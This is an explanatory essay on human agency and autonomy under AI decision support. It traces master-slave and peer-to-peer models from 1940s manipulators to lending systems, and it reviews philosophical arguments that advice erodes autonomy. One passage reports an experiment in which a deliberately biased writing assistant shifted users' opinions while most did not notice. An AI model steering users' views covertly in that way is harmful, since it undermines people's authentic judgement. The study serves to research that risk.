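# Human agency and autonomy under AI decision support: the master-slave and peer-to-peer models

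## The two models and the terms they use

In AI decision support, a person uses the output of an artificial-intelligence system, such as a score, a forecast or a recommended action, to help make a decision. Doctors use it for diagnoses, judges for parole decisions and banks for loans. Writers on machines have described the relation between the person and the system using two contrasting models. In the *master-slave model*, the human commands and the machine only executes. In the *peer-to-peer model*, human and machine can each propose, question, ask for help and hand over work.

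A couple's loan application shows the difference. An adviser at a German bank described the case to Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) for *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending that draws on interviews with 19 experts from banks, regulators, debt counselling and elsewhere. The husband has accepted a severance offer because he is about to retire. His pension starts in exactly ten months, and the severance pay will easily cover the gap. He is probably a sound borrower, but he currently has no income.

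Suppose the loan officer works with a system that only carries out orders. It fetches the couple's account history when she tells it to, and calculates the monthly payment when she types in the amount. When she asks for the ratio of payments to income, the result is meaningless because the income is zero, but the system doesn't flag it. She reads the pension letter, works out that the money will last, and approves the loan. If the couple had a car loan that she forgot to look up, the system wouldn't alert her to that either.

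A different system can act without waiting for her order. It recommends refusal as soon as the application arrives and lists the missing income as the reason. She enters the pension date and the severance sum. The system recalculates, withdraws its recommendation, and displays a new warning about the car loan. It also proposes a longer repayment term that would make both debts affordable. She checks the figures and accepts the longer term. On the next application, the data favor neither approval nor refusal, so the system passes the file to her without a recommendation. On the one after that, she is unsure and asks for a comparison with past borrowers.

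Tian Lu of Arizona State University tested one part of this arrangement in a field experiment that encouraged loan officers to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The officers then made more accurate and fairer decisions, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

"Master-slave" is a historical engineering term that many organisations have dropped. It is hard to avoid because the literature on human-machine relations, including the work of critics, still uses it. *Beyond the Command* (2021), a feminist study of the design of social machines, argues that designing machines for total subservience invokes histories of slavery and colonialism and makes such relations look normal. Renaming the arrangement wouldn't answer this objection.

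Engineers use more neutral terms that come close to the two models. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) separates *vertical* cooperation, in which one agent supervises another, from *horizontal* cooperation, in which agents share tasks and none has authority over the others. It adds *debative* cooperation, in which agents with the same know-how do the same task and compare their views. These terms don't match the models exactly, because vertical and horizontal cooperation differ in who has authority, whereas the peer-to-peer model, as defined above, concerns the moves open to each side. Even with the more active system, only the officer has the authority to sign the loan.

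### Four rights that the models bundle together

The phrase "the human commands" conflates at least four rights: setting the goal, dividing the work, deciding the case, and overruling. A bank, for example, can give each right to a different person.

The goal seldom belongs to the person at the screen. In the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied, management decides what counts as an acceptable risk and IT staff build those decisions into the system as rules. The system then rates the applicant from the bank's own data and from an outside credit score, usually that of the agency Schufa, and shows a traffic light. Green means that staff should generally approve the loan, and red that they should reject it. (Some of the staff called this AI. Managers explained that it was a set of fixed rules with no machine learning in it.)

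Yellow means the system has reached no clear result. The loan officer must then call in a risk analyst, who looks at the application afresh and can decide largely independently of the system. Here humans have set the goal and the machine divides the work, since its output determines which applicants get an individual review. *Role definition* is deciding which tasks or cases go to the human and which to the machine. In *AI delegation*, which some papers call inversion, the AI decides which cases to hand to the human. In *human delegation*, the human decides which cases to hand to the AI.

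People chose the rules that turn the light yellow, so the machine may not be what defines the roles in these banks. Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, make a related distinction between who has control in a system and how that control is allocated. Designers can fix the allocation beforehand (the human drives in the city, the AI on the motorway), or the parties can negotiate it as they go. From interviews with researchers, they conclude that in most cases the system itself allocates control. But even for negotiation, designers have to write the conditions in advance. Who defines the roles can therefore differ between a single case and the system's design.

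*Decision authority* is the right to make the final choice in a case, and it can move between human and AI while the rest of the arrangement stays largely unchanged. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender that has moved it twice. Loan officers decided from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has produced a report recommending a verdict, amount, interest rate and term. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and writes down the reasons. Every application passes through both the AI and an officer, so nobody selects cases for human review. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a smaller shift, in which a random half of a group of lenders received a slider that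 let them adjust a machine-generated credit score using their own judgement, and the other half did not.

The right to overrule is the right to set aside a result that someone or something else has already produced. German bank staff have this right in some circumstances. One banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave that the standard process could not handle, so an employee worked through it entirely by hand. A bank could also give the machine this right, for instance by having the software block any loan above a set limit, whatever the officer has decided.

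If the officer loses enough of the four rights, the master-slave model is reversed, with the machine giving orders and the human carrying them out. She asks the customer the questions on the screen, types in the answers, waits for the colour and tells the customer the result. The front-desk advisers in the German study do some of this work, since part of their job is to make sure the customer's finances are entered correctly, but they may also depart from the system's result.

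The reversal can happen without any change in the rules. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and at banks a human formally made the lending decision. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the Schufa credit score itself as the decision. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, the Court relied on the referring court's account that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The bank still had formal authority to decide, but in practice that authority had mostly passed to whoever computed the score.

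### Agency, autonomy and felt control

Researchers do not use the terms "agency" and "autonomy" consistently to describe what a person stands to lose in such a reversal. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from three decades of human-computer interaction research and found explicit definitions of either term in only 58. Many authors use the two interchangeably, but four concepts need to be distinguished.

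*Human agency* is a person's capacity to act on purpose and affect the outcome. Studies of usage records define it more narrowly, as the degree of control and responsibility that users keep in completing a task (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) separates agency from control, using "agency" only for the intention that starts an action and "control" for the means of carrying it out.

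*Personal autonomy* means governing one's actions by one's own competent judgement and values. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives it two conditions, which philosophers have developed in detail. Competence requires capacities such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that the values behind the action be the person's own. The paper adds that someone can lose autonomy in one domain of skill, such as judging creditworthiness, and keep it in all others.

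*Machine autonomy* is only how far a system acts without human input, and it has little in common with personal autonomy. *Felt control* is how much control a person reports having.

A person can have any one of these without another. Bennett and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment that separates agency from felt control. Electrodes stimulated a person's muscles and triggered a response before the person could make it. When the pulse was delayed slightly, but still came before the person's own reaction, the person felt more strongly that they had acted, even though the electrodes had started the movement.

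Agency without much personal autonomy is more ordinary. A loan officer might approve forty loans a week, each affecting a household, and over the years come to think of a good borrower as anyone the score favors. She is effective, but it's doubtful that the standard is her own. Her sense of control can also mislead her, because a run of smooth approvals feels like mastery. Buijsman and colleagues point out that people can feel fluent without performing correctly, and so lose track of whether their decisions serve their aims.

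More machine autonomy doesn't necessarily mean less human agency or autonomy. For *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) interviewed people developing decision support for air traffic management, who wanted to automate the small scheduling decisions so that operators could work on larger tactical and strategic ones. This would increase both machine autonomy and human agency, but the study didn't measure whether the project team's hopes came true.

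A system with hardly any machine autonomy can still damage personal autonomy. For example, a credit-scoring system runs only when somebody enters an application, but if it doesn't indicate when a score is likely to be wrong, the loan officer can't tell when to rely on it, and her competence suffers. Greater machine autonomy also doesn't have to harm personal autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who leaves much of the coding to an AI assistant may lose some skill without losing anything important, provided that the two together produce better code than the programmer did alone.

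A machine's autonomy may not determine how much control people feel they have. One banking expert complained to Züger and colleagues about online loan forms that have no free-text field, so applicants can't enter circumstances the form doesn't ask about. Such a form does nothing on its own, but it could easily leave an applicant feeling powerless. A standing order that pays the rent automatically each month probably wouldn't have that effect, even though it acts without anyone's involvement.

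### The Human Agency Scale

Researchers who want to count and compare need something coarser than these distinctions. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the *Human Agency Scale*, which has five levels:

- **H1:** the AI does the task entirely alone.
- **H2:** the AI needs a little human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** human and AI form an equal partnership, "outperforming either alone".
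- **H4:** the AI needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** the AI cannot function unless a human is involved continuously.

H1 and H2 suit automation, and H3 to H5 suit what economists call augmentation, where the technology adds to what a worker can do. The scale reverses the perspective of the familiar levels of driving automation, which measure how much the machine can do. A higher level is not inherently better. For example, H1 may be right for a bank that wants routine repayment reminders sent on time.

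The scale grades how much the AI depends on the human, which isn't the same as how much the human decides. This affects how to read any result obtained with it. The officer who types in answers and passes on the colour of a traffic light sits near H5 by the scale's wording, since the system could not work without her, but she holds none of the four rights. The same mismatch appears in a 2026 study in which Shao and colleagues had a language model sort conversations with the chatbot Claude. The label for H4 was "human leads, AI assists", but its definition still covered only an AI that requires human input.

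The other peculiarity is that H3 includes success in its definition, so the scale has no place for an equal partnership that does worse than the human alone. H3 assumes *complementarity*, which means that the human and the AI err on different cases, so the pair could beat the better of the two alone. Whether a pair actually does so has to be measured. The Chinese lender hopes to benefit from complementarity. Its AI draws on more than 20,000 variables, and its officers ask about things that are hard to put into a variable, such as whether the borrower's family would help in a bad year.

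### Two questions and the evidence for them

Distinguishing the terms still leaves open who defines the roles of human and machine, and how that affects performance and the autonomy of the people involved.

No single kind of evidence is enough. Philosophers can work out by argument what would count as a loss of autonomy, but not how often it occurs. Economists derive who should hold authority from assumptions about what each side knows and wants, so their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of decision authority by assigning it at random, but usually on short tasks that matter little to the participants. Field experiments do this in real jobs, but often at a single firm or platform. Usage records show what people actually do, but their coverage is limited. The 249,834 conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed in 2026, for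 example, come from one provider's chatbot and exclude its agent products, which carry out longer pieces of work. Surveys can measure wishes and felt control, which usage records don't capture directly, but they depend on people knowing the answers.

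## How the relationship has been described since the 1940s

People often describe the history of AI as a progression from tool to partner. In *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, Abbass (2019) writes that the human has always been the master and the tool a "slave that has no mind of its own", and that AI promised to change this. In *The working relationship between AIs and humans isn't master/slave*, an opinion article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Loukides (2018) calls humans and AIs collaborators.

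Engineers and psychologists have written about the relationship between people and machines since the late 1940s. In their accounts, the rights to set the goal, divide the work, decide the case and overrule decisions shifted at different times, and not always towards the machine. These accounts therefore only partly fit the story of a shift from master-slave to peer-to-peer.

### Manipulators for radioactive material

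Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois used the name "master-slave" for a device that let an operator handle dangerous material from behind a shielding wall. When the operator moved a handle, a pair of tongs on the far side made the same movement. Chun, Rimando and Hamel (2025), in *DOE Robot Perspective*, date the invention to 1948 and say it was meant to protect the operator from radiation. An Argonne report, *Master-Slave Manipulator*, describes "slave hands" that follow the master hands "in complete synchronism".

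Goertz, one of the laboratory's engineers, later explained in *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* (1961) that his group chose the name "master-slave" because a master arm controlled a slave arm. He added that the whole system really becomes the slave of the human operator. The terms first referred to two pieces of equipment and only later to a person and a machine.

Goertz's master-slave arms let the operator feel what the tongs touched, because a push on the slave arm produced a reaction in the master arm. Goertz considered this very important, since an arm that doesn't yield can easily damage whatever it meets. With an earlier Argonne manipulator, the operator had used a separate switch for each motion and worked mostly by trial and error. Goertz estimated that the new arms were about ten times as fast for most laboratory work, as long as they could carry the load. They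 were still far slower than bare hands. An Air Force laboratory had found that jobs took six to ten times as long, which Goertz thought optimistic because the testers had picked jobs that the manipulator could do.

Even the original master-slave machine sent information in both directions. But it couldn't propose or refuse a movement, and the operator kept all four rights.

### Fitts's list

An arm that copies a hand leaves little work to divide. Air traffic control leaves a great deal, and in 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report on it for the US National Research Council. They wanted a general answer to "the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines". Part of their answer was a list of eleven comparisons, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint. In shortened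 form:

| Humans surpass present-day machines at | Present-day machines surpass humans at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising | storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
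| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list means a designer should give each function to whichever side does it better. This gives the designer the right to divide the work before the system is in use, and the air traffic controller has no say in it. The list also leaves decision authority with the human, but it does so because the machines of 1951 were bad at judgment, and that could change. Fitts and his co-authors warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of human skills might affect how the work should be divided.

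Later writers changed the entries in Fitts' list. In the 1951 version, humans had the better long-term memory. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine* (Cummings, 2014) includes a table called "Fitts' list" in which machine memory is ideal for literal reproduction and human memory is better for principles and strategies.

Critics found deeper faults, many of which de Winter and Dodou collect. The list leaves out fatigue, job satisfaction and the organisation around the worker, as well as tasks that people and machines both do well or both do badly. It also suggests a fixed division of tasks, although a controller watching three aircraft may need less help than one watching thirty. Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected this approach entirely. They argued that using a computer's strengths to make up for human weaknesses also creates new human strengths and weaknesses, which designers often fail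 to anticipate. For example, when a bank installs software to read payslips, the loan officer checks the software instead of typing, and she may be worse at checking. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to work out how to make machines good team players instead of asking "who does what".

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of what engineers actually automate. They argue that performance is the main driver and that the list captures this simply and across many fields. They may well be right, but what engineers do doesn't determine who ought to have the final say. Engineers may also have their own reasons for liking such lists, as Cummings reports that many control engineers see the human as "a mere disturbance in the system", to be designed out if possible. Researchers were still using the list in 2025, when Mol, Prendergast and colleagues returned to it in *Fitts' List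 Revisited* for an experiment on a physical task that a person and a robot carried out together.

### Licklider's symbiosis

The idea of a machine as a colleague is almost as old. Licklider (1960) took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* from biology, where symbiosis means two dissimilar organisms living in close union, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. He wrote that earlier machines had only extended the human arm or eye. He wanted people to be able to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own".

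Licklider's evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments on speech into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. His record still bears on the right to set the goal, because he found that what he chose to attempt depended "to an embarrassingly great extent" on whether the clerical work was feasible. His tools limited which problems he could choose, even though the choice was formally his. A computer that took over the plotting would have given him more options and left him the right to choose among them.

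In the partnership Licklider proposed, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, define the criteria and judge the results. They also handle the rare cases the computer has no routine for. The computer tests the hypotheses, runs simulations and draws the graphs. It could also suggest a course of action, as the American air-defence system SAGE already did. Licklider gave the machine a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant. Judged by the four rights, this partnership is close to the master-slave model, but the machine may do some of what a peer does.

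Licklider wanted one change that would shift authority over small decisions to computers. Instead of specifying every step, people would give a computer a goal and leave the choice of steps to it, as they do when instructing other people. He pointed out that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route.

Two other passages in Licklider fit poorly with a history that ends in partnership. In the first, he observed that the people left in some large automated systems were "there more to help than to be helped", because they did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. The bank adviser who types a customer's finances into the scoring system has this kind of job, though Licklider was writing before most banks had a computer. In the second, he treated the partnership as temporary. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant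 future, and said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) examined how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked at those depths without human help. The compromise was *supervisory control*, in which a computer runs the machine by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it, reprograms it or takes over.

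For example, an operator using SUPERMAN, an experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s, taught a mechanical arm to remove a nut from a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the resistance. If the resistance was high, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the sequence. If it was low, the arm put the nut in a box. Afterwards, the operator could run the job with one button. The program, not the operator, then determined when the nut was off. The operator could overrule the program by pulling on the master arm, which restored manual control.

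Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for a scale of ten levels of automation, which Cummings gives in the wording of a later revision. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, and at level 3 it narrows them to a few. At level 4 it "suggests one alternative", and at level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". The human has decision authority at all of these five levels, but from level 3 onward may choose only among the options the computer has kept.

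Authority passes from the human to the computer between levels 5 and 6. At level 6 the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", so the loan officer can only overrule its decision, and only within that time. If she goes to lunch without responding, a level 6 system pays out the loan, whereas a level 5 system would wait for her approval.

The higher levels weaken even that right. The computer acts and then informs the human (level 7), informs the human only if asked (level 8), or informs the human only if it decides to (level 9). An officer can't reverse a decision she hasn't heard of, even if the rules still allow it. At level 10 the computer acts autonomously, "ignoring the human".

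Cummings notes that the scale is mainly about who has authority to make the final decision, and much less about how the two sides might collaborate. The scale leaves out who set the goal and who chose the level. It also has no level at which the computer asks for help or the human questions the computer's reasons, so it can't represent much of the peer-to-peer model.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scheme so that designers could choose a separate level for each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Suppose two banks use software that recommends a verdict on each loan but leaves the decision to the officer. At the first bank, the officer collects and reads the documents herself. At the second, software gathers the data and condenses it into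 a score, and the officer sees only the score and the recommendation. Both systems are at level 4 for the decision, but the second officer has little independent information with which to judge the recommendation. Parasuraman and colleagues make a related point when they write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

Aviation offers a clear case of a human and a machine handling different stages of a task. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust after take-off from New York. The captain considered a nearby airport and chose to land on the Hudson River. Cummings describes how the Airbus's control system meanwhile trimmed the plane, computed the best glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain. The captain had full authority over the decision, and the machine did much of the work of carrying it out. Air France Flight 447,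 which crashed the same year, went wrong at the first stage, when ice caused the sensors to give false readings. The pilots still had authority over the plane but couldn't cope with the uncertainty.

Advocates of human-centred AI conclude from cases like the Hudson landing that designers should aim for a high degree of both automation and human control. They object to any single scale on which more of one has to mean less of the other.

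### Collaborative control

Under supervisory control, a person has to notice when the machine needs help. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) instead describes a model for remotely driven vehicles in which the robot "works as a peer and makes requests of the human", who is not always "in charge".

Suppose an operator tells a rover to reach a ridge. The rover plans a route and sets off, but its camera picks up a dark shape that could be a rock or a shadow, and its software can't tell which. The rover sends the operator a question. If the operator replies that the shape is a shadow, the software weighs the reply against its other data before changing the route, and may disregard it. If nobody replies, the rover continues with its existing plan. The operator can also interrupt to ask about the rover's condition or to give unrequested advice, which the software weighs too.

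Much of the change in the peer-to-peer model was in the human's position, although the word "peer" could suggest that the robot had risen to the human's rank. Fong and colleagues proposed to treat the human as "an imprecise, limited source of information, planning and capability", like the system's other noisy modules. People still set the overall goal, but the robot divides the work from moment to moment because it decides when to ask the human for help. This makes the model an early case of AI delegation. The robot also decides small matters, such as whether to drive over a shadow. In those cases it treats the operator's answer as advice, so the operator no longer has an unconditional right to overrule it.

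The designers keep more control than the operator does. They have to define in advance what kinds of question the robot can ask. The robot adjusts the frequency and detail of its questions to each user's recorded expertise. The German banks' yellow light works in a similar way.

A robot of this kind must be self-reliant, because it may have to stay out of trouble when no one answers. It must also be aware of its situation, so that it can detect when it has a problem, and be able to adapt to different people and conditions.

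Fong and colleagues built the first version with a small mobile robot, the Pioneer-AT, connected by radio to a workstation. In a doctoral thesis also titled *Collaborative Control*, Fong (2001) added a dialogue interface and a control architecture, and examined them in several vehicle applications and a user study. In one application, one operator worked with several robots on surveillance and reconnaissance. The model suits this job because one person cannot watch every robot at once, and the robots can call for attention when they need it.

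These trials showed that engineers could build such a system and that people could use it. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of decisions, because a rover's misjudgment of a rock becomes apparent within seconds, while a bank may not learn for a year that it misjudged a borrower. The approach can also produce many questions when a task is complicated. Faults are hard to reproduce because control passes back and forth with events. This is a serious drawback in a place like a nuclear plant, where regulators expect proof that a system works.

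The claim to equality soon became more modest. Fong (2002) describes the human and the robot as "partners (if not peers)". According to Fong, Thorpe and Baur in *Robot as Partner*, the robot's questions let the human support it and make up for "inadequacies in autonomy".

### NASA's peer-to-peer project

Fong took the idea to NASA, which began a long-term programme of human and robotic exploration in January 2004. In *Peer-to-Peer Human-Robot Interaction for Space Exploration*, Fong and Nourbakhsh said that they wanted robots to work with humans "as partners and peers" instead of being "glorified tools". The robots were to help with assembly, inspection and maintenance.

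The project extended collaborative control from driving vehicles to teams of people and robots working on a shared job. Its dialogue tools were meant to let people and robots help each other. In *The Peer-to-Peer Human-Robot Interaction Project*, Fong, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2005) expected this to allow robots to work with people who knew little about robotics. *A Preliminary Study of Peer-to-Peer Human-Robot Interaction* (Fong, 2006) describes tests in which a human-robot team carried out a simulated lunar construction task, and analyses how intervention affected the team's performance.

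The 2005 paper rests on the hypothesis that interaction with people can compensate for the failures and limits of a robot's autonomy. On this view, robots became partners because they weren't good enough to work alone, rather than because they had improved enough, as a story of progress would suggest.

More capable robots may therefore need less partnership. In *Terry Fong*, a Tech Briefs interview from after the project had ended, Fong described a group of survey robots that had run for about 200 hours. They spent roughly 20 of those hours out of communications range, unable to ask anyone for help. The team allowed this because the robots could keep track of their position, avoid obstacles and come back when the work was done.

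### Teams and collaborators

Researchers now often use the label *human-autonomy teaming*, in which "autonomy" means a machine that can act without constant human input. On a common account, good team members let others see what they are doing, behave predictably, and can both give and take direction. The label doesn't specify who has the final say, since some teams have an obvious leader, such as a surgical team, and others don't, such as a group of friends moving a sofa.

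Abbass treats authority more directly. He asks how to divide work between humans and machines, who divides it and who can authorise the division. Under a fixed division, the designer settles all of this in advance. An adaptive system can reassign a task during the work, for instance in an emergency or when measurements suggest that the operator is overloaded. Either a person or software can reassign it.

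Abbass favours software agents, which he calls e-cookies, that would monitor both the machine and the human, the latter through signals such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. An e-cookie would transfer tasks to the human if it detected that someone had hacked the machine, and to the machine if it detected a suspicious change in the human's identity. In Fitts's approach, a designer divided the work using a list, whereas Abbass would give software the right to divide it. Because the software could take a case away from the person deciding it, this arrangement isn't obviously a partnership.

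Abbass nevertheless concludes that humans will "always" take part in certain decision loops, however sophisticated AI becomes. Some will be in the loop, helping to make the decision, and others on the loop, supervising from outside. This gives little assurance that any particular person will keep a role. Abbass describes an autonomous loan agent that would gather the information, analyse the risk, set the amount and authorise the loan. Humans might still supervise the lender's whole portfolio, but loan officers would no longer decide individual cases.

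Loukides describes a much more familiar relation, that of collaborators. He starts from a report about cancer doctors and Watson, IBM's question-answering system. When Watson agreed with a doctor's plan, the doctor learned nothing new, and when it disagreed, the doctor assumed it was incompetent. Loukides compares this to a consultant who gives a differing opinion and refuses to explain it. He wants the system to provide its reasons, so that the doctor can challenge them and perhaps notice something that either side had missed. Its answer would be "just another opinion", and the doctor would keep all four rights.

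The same mixture runs through descriptions of work with language models. The labels on the Human Agency Scale mention both partnership and human leadership, but they don't settle who may overrule whom. (Whether a machine can be a peer in any deeper sense is a philosophical question.)

### Has the tool become a partner?

The story of progress is most accurate about what the machine can do. Goertz's arm could only copy its operator's movements and push back. SAGE could suggest an action, Fong's rover could ask a question, and a language model can give reasons and respond to objections.

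The older arrangements persisted as these moves became possible. Chun and colleagues write in 2025 that remote-handling systems always have a human in the control process because most of the tasks need an operator's intuition and intelligence. In space, where NASA had planned for humans and robots to work as peers, human-robot interaction as of 2021 still consisted largely of people on Earth operating distant machines, either directly or through intermittent supervision. The danger of the material and the distance of the site seem to have shaped these arrangements at least as much as the period in which they were used.

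Decision authority has not moved steadily in one direction either. In 2016, loan officers at the Chinese small-business lender made the lending decisions. By 2022, an AI system made them, which put the company at the top levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. By 2024, the company had returned to level 4, with loan officers deciding and the AI advising them.

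## Philosophical arguments about autonomy and partnership

The loan officers at the Chinese small-business lender regained decision authority but not necessarily personal autonomy, because an officer can have the final say and still approve whatever the AI recommends. Three arguments from philosophers and engineers bear on such cases: that decision support can erode autonomy within a field of skill, that masters come to depend on their servants, and that a machine can't be a peer.

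### How advice can erode autonomy

Buijsman and colleagues are concerned with the person who uses the advice, such as a doctor or a judge, more than with the patient or prisoner whose case it is. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. A person is autonomous in a field of skill only if she judges competently there and acts on values that are her own.
2. Judging competently with a tool includes knowing when to rely on it and when to doubt it.
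3. Most AI systems give no dependable sign that a particular piece of advice is wrong, so their users often can't know when to doubt it.
4. A change in someone's values is authentic only if she is able to become aware of it.
5. Working with AI can change people's values without their noticing.
6. AI decision support can therefore reduce both competence and authenticity, and with them autonomy in that field.

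The claim about missing signs of failure rests on the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that people don't notice a good tool while it works. Someone digging a hole thinks about the hole, and notices the shovel only when its handle cracks. More complicated machines can also show signs of failure. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see that the patient isn't holding their breath, knows that this will spoil the images, and pauses the scan. But when an image classifier relies too heavily on colour and labels another bright yellow object a banana, the wrong label looks just like a correct one.

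Confidence scores don't solve the problem, because researchers can alter an image slightly and get a wildly wrong answer with a high score. Current techniques for explaining an AI's output haven't solved it either. In the tests that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people who saw explanations were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

One could object that this is a loss of accuracy and has little to do with autonomy. A driver with a faulty fuel gauge makes worse decisions, but it would be odd to say that she governs herself less. Buijsman and colleagues would answer that a person who can't tell whether her decisions serve her aims isn't really directing them. This answer is more convincing for a doctor who makes every diagnosis through the system than for a driver who runs out of petrol once, which suggests that the loss of autonomy depends on how much of the work is done through the tool.

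The evidence for unnoticed changes in values is thinner. In one experiment, people wrote short posts on whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that researchers had biased towards one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it contradicted that opinion. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making its errors without it. Misreading images is a defect of skill rather than a change in values, though, and neither experiment followed people for long. Buijsman and colleagues infer that such shifts accumulate over years of use.

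There is also a gap between the fourth and fifth steps. Authenticity requires that people be able to notice a change. Most participants in the experiments didn't notice one, but some did, so noticing was evidently possible. Requiring people to actually notice the change would close the gap, but it would also rule out as inauthentic much of what people absorb from parents and colleagues.

### Remedies

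Buijsman and colleagues think that designers can prevent much of the damage, mainly by changing the AI's role. When a person's job is to correct an AI that is doing the same task, mistakes are rare and hard to see, so her attention drifts and she gets little practice. They would give the human and the machine separate work. In a Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. As Buijsman and colleagues describe it, a patient went for further tests if either of them flagged a possible cancer. Screening became more sensitive, and the radiologist kept practicing the whole skill. This arrangement protects her competence but somewhat reduces her authority, since the AI can send a patient for tests and she cannot overrule it.

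Their next remedy is to add signals that the advice may be wrong, which philosophers call *defeaters*. Software could warn a doctor that a patient is unlike anyone in the training data, for instance, or show her an innocent explanation that the system has ignored. NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids might be addicted, counts painkillers bought for the patient's pet. A note that a vet prescribed them would let the doctor discount them. Buijsman and colleagues admit that they lack evidence on how well such signals work.

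A warning is little help to doctors who are afraid to act on it. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises are labelled "overprescribers" and may lose their licence or face prosecution. They have the formal authority to decide, but using it is dangerous. Better software alone wouldn't fix this, because the pressure comes from the people who treat the score as the standard.

Buijsman and colleagues suggest that professionals protect their skills by regularly doing the task without the AI, much as pilots train regularly. To protect values, they suggest *positive friction*, meaning steps that slow the user down and prompt reflection, such as asking a doctor which outcome she most wants to avoid before she sees the recommendation. They also suggest that the system adapt to each user's values. This partly conflicts with positive friction, because a system that already matches the doctor's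 values gives her less to reflect on.

Others have suggested that better estimates of uncertainty, combined with digital literacy, could preserve people's competence. In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) call this a step in the right direction but say it may not give users enough support to reflect critically. They still want designers to decide the AI's role.

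### Why deferring to a doctor seems harmless

People follow doctors and maps every day without seeming to lose any autonomy. If that is harmless, following software might be harmless too.

The argument concerns autonomy within a field. A patient who follows her doctor's diagnosis gives up no autonomy in medicine, because she had no medical skill to exercise. She still decides what happens to her body. A doctor who follows software does have medical skill, so she can lose autonomy in using it. But doctors also defer to one another, as when a family doctor accepts a cardiologist's reading of a heart trace, and few people would call that a loss of autonomy.

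Some philosophers go further and say that autonomy depends on other people. In this view, called *relational autonomy*, relationships help people form their preferences and acquire the ability to decide, so outside influence isn't automatically a threat. It is difficult to say which influences are legitimate. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, use decision theory to address this problem. Decision theory represents a choice as a table of options, possible events and the value of each result to the person choosing.

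In one example, a woman is deciding whether to buy health insurance for the next ten years. She thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of health problems. To compare the options, she multiplies the value of each result by its probability and adds the products. For premium insurance this gives (6 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.8) = 3.6. The last column covers the case where a genetic counsellor persuades her that the true risk is 60 per cent.

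| Option | Value if health problems | Value if none | Expected value at 20% risk | Expected value at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium insurance | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Basic insurance | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The counsellor's advice changes her decision from no insurance to the premium plan, but the values in the table are still hers. Kempt and colleagues count such help as support for autonomy, whether it comes from a person or a machine. By contrast, hiding the no-insurance option on a website, or imposing a fine that turned the 10 into a 2, would change the choice itself.

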